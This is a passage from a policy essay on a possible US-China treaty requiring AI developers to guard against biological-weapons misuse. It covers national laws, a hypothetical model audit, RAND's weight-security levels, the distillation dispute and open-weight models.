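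Jervis explains why it matters that a state risks only a small loss by going first. A state that can withstand being let down can wait to see what its rival does before responding, and because it doesn't need to arm itself against every possibility, it alarms its rival less. He writes that the best situation is one in which a state loses little if the other side cheats but a lot if cooperation collapses. Safeguards against biological misuse seem closer to that than limits on missiles do. A state whose rival secretly drops its filters loses some business and faces a higher risk of an outbreak, but it hasn't exposed itself to invasion.

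Some advocates of US-China talks want to stop at this kind of cooperation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical good practice, without a negotiated arms-control-style deal. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety ahead of the two governments' May 2026 summit.

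Demonstrating cooperation depends on evidence that the other side can check. Anyone can read a law, but an outsider can't easily see whether a company follows it every day. The wording of the promise also matters. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their own companies. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. He sees it as a warning for AI. A duty to red-team a model before release would at least describe an action, and a state could show that its companies had carried it out.

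### Where the interests diverge

The shared-risk argument is strongest for misuse by non-state actors. No government wants a terrorist group to have a contagious weapon, whichever country's model helped to make it. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and its American partner, calls preventing such misuse "a challenge that no country can manage alone". According to AI Safety in China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly described the planned talks with China as an effort to keep powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors.

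Accidents give rivals the same shared interest, but AI safeguards do little to prevent accidents. Even states that agreed entirely about the danger would need a different treaty to deal with it.

The argument mostly fails for secret state programmes. In the example, a state's lack of safeguards harms the state itself as much as its rival, whereas a government that builds a biological weapon expects the harm to fall mainly on others and may see the weapon as a gain. Goldsmith sees the misuse of open-weight models as a threat to all states, but accepts that individual states may still pursue biological weapons. None of the joint statement's seven recommendations mentions state weapons programmes.

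States' interests may diverge less than this suggests if biological weapons have little military use. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, the biosecurity specialist Nathan Paxton notes that such weapons could be devastating and cheap, but are slow and unpredictable. A contagious one could spread back to the country that released it. Even so, a state might want one for prestige, or because part of its bureaucracy wants the work. Safeguards on commercial chatbots affect neither motive.

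A treaty could still be worth having while state programmes continue, because it would reduce one source of risk without changing the other. But governments would be wrong to present it at home as protection against the rival's military.

### The relative-gains objection

The example assumes that each government cares only about its own losses. Critics of cooperation between rivals reply that states care about their position relative to each other. According to China-US Focus, officials considering any joint AI initiative first ask whether it would give the other side an advantage, even when both sides understand the risk.

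*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". If ψ is zero, the state ignores its rival's capability. If ψ is 1, a gain in the rival's capability reduces the state's security as much as an equal loss of its own. The paper concludes that states with a positive ψ will do too little safety work when that work slows progress.

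Applying the same formula to the invented figures shows how much rivalry an agreement can withstand. With safeguards at 4 and the competitive loss at 8, a state that complies alongside its rival scores −4 + 4ψ. A state that cheats scores −10 + 22ψ, because its rival loses 22 and it counts a fraction ψ of that loss as a gain. Cheating scores higher once ψ exceeds one third. The trust dilemma then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the treaty needs verification, which is almost unnecessary when ψ is lower. At ψ = 1, neither state gains from an agreement, because mutual safeguards and mutual negligence both score zero.

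The objection is serious, but the calculation assumes that a state welcomes its rival's epidemic losses as much as its commercial ones. Washington would hardly welcome an epidemic in China, which might soon spread to the United States. If a cheating state welcomes only its rival's competitive loss of 8, it scores −10 + 8ψ, compared with −4 for complying, so cheating is the better choice only if ψ exceeds 0.75.

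Equal duties also preserve the rivals' relative positions. If developers in both countries spend the same amount on filters and red-teaming, neither country gains on the other unless one cheats or the treaty is lopsided. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that states can make AI development safer without directly limiting its capabilities. Safeguards against biological misuse are a narrow example, since a company could comply and still build the best coding model in the world.

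This reply is less convincing for duties that are equal on paper but not in effect. A restriction on open weights would fall mainly on companies whose business depends on them. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see ambitious AI deals as a covert way to contain China's rise. He compares its position to the one it holds in nuclear weapons, where it appears to be building up towards parity before it will negotiate. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television has voiced the same suspicion about safety talks. A treaty limited to filters and testing would be less open to that suspicion than one that also governed who may publish a model.

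### Suspicion as a danger in itself

Paxton's main argument in the NTI article is that each government's beliefs about the other may do more to create a biological danger than the technology does. He starts from the difficulty of reading a state's intentions, since the tools are dual-use and an observer learns almost nothing from seeing one in use. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic tried to infer suspicious users' intentions from technical details, such as whether the work involved pathogens with pandemic potential, and from context, such as the user's country and institution. Its judgements were uncertain even though it could read the conversations, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less evidence.

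Jervis argues that leaders tend to assume the worst when evidence is ambiguous, and that suspicion in one area of rivalry spills over into others. Paxton applies both points to the calls in Washington to preserve America's lead in AI and lock China out. Chinese leaders might conclude that a country seeking superiority in a dual-use technology could also want a biological weapon, whatever it promises. If they responded by expanding their own military biology, even for defence, American officials could read that as confirmation. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind.

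A simple version of the same problem appears in the payoff example, where the 0.25 threshold applies to a government's belief about its rival. A rumour can therefore change the government's decision even if the rival's conduct stays the same. If a false report cuts the estimate from 0.3 to 0.2, the government should drop its safeguards, and its rival will then have real evidence of bad faith. Jervis gives an older example of officials reasoning their way out of cooperation. A British army memorandum of 1903 covered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border, but not what would happen if neither did.

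Paxton forecasts how leaders might reason, but offers no evidence that Beijing has changed its view of American intentions. Still, his argument gives a reason for inspections that doesn't depend on catching violators. The Korea Times column similarly recommends that the two governments see enough of each other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

A safeguards treaty could provide only part of that visibility, since its inspectors would not enter military laboratories. Inspections can also increase mistrust. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe a trade-off in which too little access leaves a state unable to trust its rival, while too much exposes secrets the rival could exploit.

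## What would each state have to write into its own law?

Inspectors need rules to judge a company's conduct against, so the two states have to agree on those rules before they negotiate inspectors' access. Each government would promise to pass a law, and the treaty's wording would determine how much that law had to contain. States have already accepted two such duties for biological weapons, and both leave nearly all the detail to each government.

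### The duties to legislate that states already have

Article IV of the BWC requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to outlaw biological weapons and to stop anyone from developing, making or keeping them. The duty applies on the member's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, according to CBW Events, a site that reports on the convention's meetings. Article III's ban on helping others acquire such weapons covers private groups as well as states.

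A member can take years to pass the laws a treaty requires. The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1975, but Congress didn't pass the criminal law that implements it, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, until 1990. Members also can't easily tell which others have legislated. In 1991 they agreed to include their relevant laws and regulations in their yearly declarations to one another, but the Arms Control Association describes these exchanges as largely unsuccessful. National implementation was still among the seven topics before a BWC working group that met in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events (2026).

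Because the Security Council adopted resolution 1540 (April 2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it binds every UN member, including the few states outside the BWC. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control related materials, for example through physical protection, border checks and export controls. A Council committee collects reports on what states have done, and nearly every state has sent at least one. But a report can show that a statute exists without showing that anyone enforces it, and the committee cannot punish a state whose laws are poor.

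Neither text mentions AI, though a government could read both as covering it. If a chatbot gives serious help with a weapon, controlling the chatbot is arguably a "necessary measure". But another government could call a voluntary code of conduct sufficient, and its rival would have no clause to cite in objection. A reciprocal treaty would need to name the duties, the models they apply to and the responsible authority.

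Detailed rules are hard to keep current, because AI tests go out of date within months and treaties take years to amend. The states could put the technical limits in an annex that a smaller body can change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligence, would let the head of a new international agency change some limits at once if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. Rivals might prefer to require both states' consent, but then either could block an update that affected its own companies.

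### The closest drafts

Four published proposals come reasonably close to the treaty in question. The only one about biology is *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which INHR, a non-profit based in Geneva, put to BWC states in December 2025. It grew out of a dialogue on military AI among American, Chinese and other experts. The fourteen organisations that endorse its twenty points include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, Tianjin University's biosafety centre in China and St Petersburg State University in Russia. None is a government, and the recommendations are voluntary.

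The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has firmer duties and would ideally cover military models too. It treats biological weapons as one of several forms of misuse. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with national measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, then adds international institutions to keep those measures in place. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) sets out the licensing scheme in more detail for the American government.

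| Proposal | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Who checks | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training computation above a limit that AI safety institutes set | Red-teaming and other model tests; audits of security and governance | Public institutes test models; accredited private firms may do the other audits | The state must halt development of a model that poses unacceptable risk |
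| INHR | A dangerous biological capability | Regular safety tests, government red-teaming, a national contact point | Governments, with experts from several sectors | Governments consider "appropriate consequences" |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10²² operations for reporting, 10²⁴ for a ban | Reports before training; limits on AI research; monitored chips | An international agency, helped by a domestic one | Domestic penalties, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
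| ControlAI | 10²⁵ operations | Licences for training, large computing centres and applications | An independent national regulator | No licence, or an order to shut the model down |

INHR has the right subject but sets no penalties. The other three have stronger enforcement, but they are mainly designed to stop humans losing control of AI. An earlier version of the Conditional Treaty, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, would let developers build a general model if they could show its risk of escaping control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. Nobody could calculate a figure like that for biological misuse, because it depends on how many people want to attempt an attack and how far they would get.

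Article IX of the superintelligence draft is probably the most useful clause for a biological treaty, although it isn't about biology. It obliges each state to create or empower a domestic agency, let that agency impose penalties proportionate to the violation, and amend its own statutes where necessary. This goes well beyond "any necessary measures", and it would work equally well for a ban on releasing models without biological safeguards. A negotiator could combine it with INHR's biological trigger and the Conditional Treaty's audits.

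### One model, from the first test to the notice

Suppose states A and B have both passed such a law, and on 1 March a company in A finishes training a chatbot called Heron.

The company must red-team Heron for biological misuse before releasing it. Its testers, some of them virologists, work with the safeguards off to learn what Heron can do, and again with them on to learn what a customer could get from it. The law should require both tests, since a company that reported only the second could release a very capable model behind a filter that later fails. INHR recommends testing models together with the software and robots they might operate, so the testers also connect Heron to some biological design tools. INHR also warns red teams against confirming a danger in the laboratory if doing so could create a dangerous agent, and suggests safe stand-ins.

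By 20 March the testers have found that Heron, with its safeguards off, solves laboratory problems better than most specialists. The law now needs a threshold at which further duties begin, and people who favour regulation disagree about what should trigger them. Scholefield and colleagues set out two positions. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe, but that passing doesn't prove it dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He wants tests that would convince anyone, such as a randomised trial. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do.

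Active Site's novice trial is close to what Righetti asks for, but if the law required such trials before imposing duties, the duties would come too late for most models. Nor can any developer prove that a chatbot will never help an attacker. A workable compromise might be to impose the duties once a model reaches an agreed test score and let the developer present evidence for lighter ones. The duties would then apply to Heron because of its score alone, before anyone has shown that it would help a real attacker.

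Most existing proposals use training computation instead, which Evo 2 shows is a poor measure for biology. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of training data, by a common rule of thumb. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from about nine trillion DNA letters, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fifth of ControlAI's threshold, so Evo 2 would not need a test under that proposal. The superintelligence draft would forbid a training run of that size unless two-thirds of the agency's council made an exception, for instance for medical technology. Neither limit depends on what the model can do with a virus. INHR's trigger, a capability that could lead to harm on a global scale, fits the problem much better, provided both states can agree on how to test for it.

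On 23 March the company reports its results to A's national authority, and the independent audit begins. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, government institutes would test the model itself, with access to some or all of its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. This division seems sensible for biology, where testers may see answers that nobody should publish. A developer usually knows best how to bring out its own model's full abilities, but it also has a reason not to find anything alarming.

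The authority can't certify Heron as safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said current evaluations can't support that kind of assurance. The authority can check that the company ran the agreed tests, repeat some of them and look for faults the company missed. Here the auditors find that the filter covers the public chatbot but not the version that Heron's business customers use. The company fixes this, the auditors test again, and the authority allows release on 2 May.

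The law also has to specify what happens if the authority fails to act. Under the superintelligence draft, a developer may begin a reported training run if the agency hasn't responded within thirty days, though the agency can extend the period. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but an overworked or complacent one could approve a dangerous model without reviewing it. For models above a biological threshold, a safer rule would prohibit release until the authority has made a decision, with a right of appeal against delay.

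A's authority then sends B a notice listing the model's version, the threshold it crossed, the tests and auditors used, and the safeguards in place. The notice leaves out the test questions, Heron's answers and the details of any remaining weakness, because a leak could help the people the treaty is meant to stop. INHR recommends that every government name one official technical contact for such exchanges. B would also need a way to check that the notice is true, which is a separate problem.

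In July an update switches Heron's filter off for nine days. The company finds no sign that anyone misused the model. The law should still require a report, since a missing filter is much easier to correct than an outbreak, and A should tell B, whose residents may use Heron too. But if every report leads to a large fine, companies will be tempted to keep quiet. A lower penalty for prompt reporting would help, while anyone who falsifies records could face prosecution or have the model suspended. The superintelligence draft also requires states to protect employees who reveal violations, and a biological treaty could borrow that provision almost unchanged.

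These penalties fall on the company, so B needs a remedy against A if A's authority never enforces them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international body that would certify states whose regulation meets agreed standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. But with only two parties, there might be no third body that both would trust to withdraw a certificate.

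### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union is closest to this design. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate and red-team the models, secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a specialised biological tool may not count as general-purpose, and the Act doesn't cover systems that states use only for military purposes.

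The incident rule also has a large gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to health, so Heron's nine days without a filter probably wouldn't qualify. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the duty has "key limitations", but also notes that Article 78(5) lets EU regulators share what they learn with American ones. Article 78(5) applies to any country that has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with the EU, so in principle EU regulators could share information with China in the same way.

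California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California also defines these incidents mostly by harm. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion is 0.01% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

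New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, which allows 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* objects that neither state sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release or lets anyone block a release. Under either law, Heron's company could have published its plan, found the danger, written it up and released the model the same week.

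The US federal government asks for less than individual US states do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary system for developers to give officials access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before it goes to selected partners. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, says a classified test of hacking ability decides which models qualify. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as creating compulsory licensing. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, describes the order as a reduced version of a draft that Trump withdrew because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI.

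In practice the government may have more control than the order suggests. Sen, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that within weeks officials had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two leading models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, goes further and calls the American use of export controls a de facto licensing regime. These accounts suggest that Washington can restrain a release when it wants to. But an informal practice would be poor evidence of treaty compliance, because officials can change it overnight and an inspector has no published rule to compare it with.

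A lasting duty would need an act of Congress. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only above 10²⁶ operations, so it too would miss Evo 2. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred US states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in early December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

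The outcome of that dispute would matter to Beijing, which would want one American authority to answer for every developer. Separate state laws can't provide that. Federal officials have also opposed some of the state laws that come closest to the treaty's duties. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill then died, although a Republican had written it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it is unclear what form their work on AI will take.

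Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before the public can use their services. The authorities designed this review mainly to control what chatbots say, but MacCarthy thinks they could easily adapt it to safety. He adds that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. If so, Beijing already has a point at which an official can stop a release, which California and New York lack. However, the 2023 rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a model meant only for foreign customers could escape review.

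China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons and sorts biotechnology research into three levels of risk, with stricter rules for the higher two. It imposes duties on laboratories and the organisations that run them. It provides the criminal prohibition that the BWC requires, but as enacted it doesn't require AI developers to test their models. To carry out the treaty, China would have to connect its review of AI services to its biosecurity rules, probably by adding biological tests to the review.

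None of these laws seems to oblige a regulator to tell a rival government that a dangerous model exists. The EU's provision is optional, and under the American and Chinese systems, reports go to each country's own officials. The notice about Heron would be the most novel part of the treaty, though it is only a page or two long and takes almost no effort to send.

### Does the design fit China's political system?

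*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with real independence from political decisions, and a ControlAI brief written for any country likewise proposes turning AI safety institutes into independent licensing bodies. This would be very hard to achieve in China, where regulators work under the Communist Party's leadership and enforcement often comes in campaigns that follow the leadership's current priorities. If the leadership decided that a laboratory mattered to the national effort, a regulator could hardly overrule it. A treaty that demanded independence might therefore produce an agency that is independent in name but unable to refuse anyone a license.

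Local government is a further difficulty, because provincial officials gain from growth and prestige, and a successful AI company brings both. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed when Beijing bypassed the local authorities and sent its own inspection teams. More central control can therefore make regulation more reliable in China, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption in the drafts.

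The United States doesn't meet the independence standard either. ControlAI wants Congress to move the American safety institute out of the Department of Commerce and put it under commissioners from both parties, but Congress hasn't done so. If the treaty made independence a condition, both states would be in breach as soon as it took effect.

The proposed remedy is to judge regulators by their competence and by results that others can check. The treaty would require each state to have an authority with enough qualified staff, access to every covered model, and the power to stop a release, but each state would decide how to appoint its officials. The treaty could also require the authority to examine each model before release, keep the records for several years, and reach the same result as an outside team when both test the same model. China could meet these terms with a ministry under Party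 control, and the United States with an office in the Department of Commerce.

Advocates of this approach point to China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections with Chinese bodies that are no more independent of the Party than the AI regulators are. These inspections show that Chinese officials can work to an international technical standard alongside foreign inspectors. But the precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-armed state, has a voluntary agreement with the IAEA and decides which civilian plants are eligible for inspection. A safeguards treaty would have to cover every developer above the threshold, including any that Beijing would prefer to exclude.

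Judging a regulator by its results also works better for uranium than for AI. An inspector can weigh nuclear material and compare the figure with the plant's accounts. An AI regulator's results are mostly records that it and the company produce themselves, and a regulator under pressure to protect a favoured company could make those records look excellent even if its oversight was weak. Having an outside team repeat some of the tests would catch some of this. If the treaty requires less independence from national regulators, each state will therefore want to check more of the other's regulatory work itself.

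## How could model weights be protected, and what about models already published?

Filters, audits and incident reports only work while the developer controls its model. A thief who copies Heron's weights leaves its filter behind and can retrain the copy until it stops refusing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found that, besides the weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into, is harder to protect than the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4.

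### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor log-ins |
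| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

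SL3 best fits a treaty against misuse by non-state actors because it is the first level to cover terrorist groups and a company's own employees. Insiders are a concern. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

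The upper levels depend more on judgement. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND also didn't intend its lists of measures as a compliance standard, so negotiators couldn't simply copy them into a treaty. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, is an attempt to write such a standard for the top level.

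Developers don't seem to publish their own position on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres, offers a personal estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic doesn't give itself a RAND level, but it does publish details of its security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4, partly to stop people from stealing the weights. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, which is well short of claiming that it could keep out a determined state. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much extreme security would slow its work, although these lacked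 equivalent physical protection, and it planned to run some systems in isolation soon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to make novel biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that recommendation alone, but it has made further commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Companies therefore face the same trust dilemma as states. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, the policy recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". That wording is closer to SL2 than to SL3, so a treaty aimed at terrorists and disgruntled employees would probably need to be stricter.

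### Governments that guard weights and steal them

If a treaty required SL4 or SL5, each government would have to help its companies keep out the other government's spies. But its own intelligence service may want to steal the other side's weights. Both states have large hacking operations. RAND cites leaked documents showing that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and remarks by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The officials who know most about protecting data centres from state hackers may work alongside people who break into foreign ones. They would be reluctant to discuss defences with a rival, because a good defence can reveal which attacks its designers know about.

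A mutual promise not to steal weights would be very hard to verify. A thief only copies the weights, so the victim may not notice, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking is not an encouraging precedent.

Anthropic suggests that developers should design their security to withstand the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and that members of the regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. This would make protection much cheaper. Between rival states, though, a company in state A would have to believe that B's spies no longer wanted to steal its weights. A treaty on biological safeguards gives B no reason to stop wanting them, because B could still gain commercially and militarily from A's best model.

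A more realistic clause would set SL3 as the minimum in both countries and not cover espionage between the two governments. Each state would benefit from keeping the other's models away from criminals and terrorists, even while the two spied on each other. An intelligence service might still steal a model and then let it leak. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The treaty could therefore require each government to guard any model weights it holds to the same standard as a company, without requiring it to explain how it got them. Inspectors could hardly check this, but each government would have its own reasons to comply.

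None of these levels would protect weights from the developer's own government, which may be able to order the company to hand them over. RAND adds that companies will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services run domestic operations.

Protecting weights also does little to protect knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation. A rival state could use it to train a similar model, but a terrorist group would still lack the computing power, so such a leak matters less to a treaty about non-state actors.

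### The distillation dispute

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that the method is neither new nor illegal in itself, and that developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The United States objects to companies covertly distilling someone else's model on a large scale.

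In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that their models had been targets of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic claimed that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. The White House made a similar accusation in April. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA said in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the campaigns had run since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

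Beijing denies this. Its commerce ministry first responded in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. In September it called the charges groundless and a pretext for monopoly. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing has also accused American developers of training their models on Chinese ones.

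The detailed figures come from competitors of the accused, though three government agencies have now endorsed the general charge. The Chinese ministry's position is a little awkward because it both denies the conduct and defends it as normal.

Distillation probably transfers less dangerous biology than theft of the weights would. If the teacher model's filter blocks hazardous virology, the student model isn't trained on those answers. The student may still become better at reasoning about experiments, and it doesn't acquire the filter, which is separate software. Securing the weights would not prevent distillation, because distillers use the same service as ordinary customers. A biological treaty can leave the dispute over who copied whom to the trade talks. It needs only to require that developers test a student model as thoroughly as any other.

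### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once a developer has published its model's weights, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. By then, users have saved the model, and some will have posted it elsewhere. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

A developer can't reliably repair a published model. When Heron's filter failed for nine days, the company could restore it for every customer at once. If Heron had been open-weight, anyone who preferred the version without a filter could have kept it. A published model may also become more dangerous over time, as people find better ways to retrain it or connect it to tools.

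Safeguards on closed models therefore delay access only until open models catch up. If open models were six months behind, perfect protection of a closed model would delay free access to similar help by about six months. The gap appears to be fairly small. Guerra's team at RAND described some open-weight models as almost as capable as the best closed ones, and Moonshot claims that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, achieves world-class results on several tests. But The Straits Times describes the leading American models as more powerful, though more expensive, than their Chinese competitors. None of these accounts gives the gap in months. Negotiators would also need to know the gap in virology, which could differ from the gap in general ability.

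Chinese open models are already in wide use. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate from July that they accounted for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, and names Airbnb and DoorDash as American companies that use Chinese models. Yang reports that by September Chinese models handled about two-thirds of the text that OpenRouter processed for users in the Global South. These figures don't measure the whole market, because OpenRouter's data leave out every copy that people run on their own machines. Its customers can also switch models easily and may be unusually sensitive to price.

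### The case for openness

Many of these users have good reasons to prefer an open model. It is often cheaper, and no foreign government can switch it off. MacCarthy argues that Washington's use of export controls to restrict American models has shown other countries that such models "might vanish overnight". In July dozens of startups wrote to the Trump administration to warn against strict curbs on foreign models. They thought it should consider such curbs only for government use.

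Publishing a model's weights also helps people find its faults. Outside researchers had Evo 2's weights and could retrain the model, which let them show that its developers had only partly removed its ability to work with human viruses. A treaty inspector could likewise download a rival's open model and test it without asking permission. With a closed model, the inspector would depend on the company for access and would need some way to confirm which model is running.

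The evidence on novices also gives some support to advocates of openness. The chatbots in Active Site's trial had their safety filters off, much like an open model with its safeguards removed, and the trial still found no large benefit. This weighs against treating every open chatbot as a serious biological danger, although newer models may help more. A general ban on open models would also harm many users to stop a small number of attackers.

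### Options short of a ban

MacCarthy wants auditors to test models, including open-weight models from China, before release. They would use standards from a neutral technical body and cover biological weapons among other subjects. The United States would enforce this through cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which could host a foreign open model only after it had passed. In a reciprocal treaty, the same rule would have to apply to American models, or Beijing would reasonably see it as a trade barrier. Open models would also need different tests from closed ones. Because users can remove an open model's refusals, a high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety, and testers would need to find out what the model can do without safeguards and after further training.

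Hosting rules would probably keep a failed model away from most casual users. They wouldn't stop a developer from releasing it through a site in a third country, and they couldn't remove private copies.

Developers can also leave hazardous data out of training. This is attractive for open models because users can easily remove a filter, but every copy of a model lacks knowledge it never learned. The retraining of Evo 2 showed that outsiders can undo some of the effect, so excluding data makes misuse take more effort and skill but doesn't prevent it. A rule about training data would therefore have limited effect if anyone could download the missing data and add it later. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats governance of biological data as a separate branch of prevention, alongside controls on general AI models and on biological tools.

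Leaving data out can hinder medical research, because someone designing a vaccine may need a model trained on human viruses. Governments could let approved laboratories use a fuller version while keeping its weights closed. Leaving data out is also harder with chatbots. Developers can filter a genome database by its labels, but knowledge about handling viruses is scattered through textbooks and papers, and much of it overlaps with ordinary medicine.

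A treaty could also let developers publish most models and hold back only those above a threshold of biological capability. Both governments seem to be moving toward something fairly similar, but MacCarthy attributes their policies at least partly to fear of hacking, so a biological treaty would need its own threshold.

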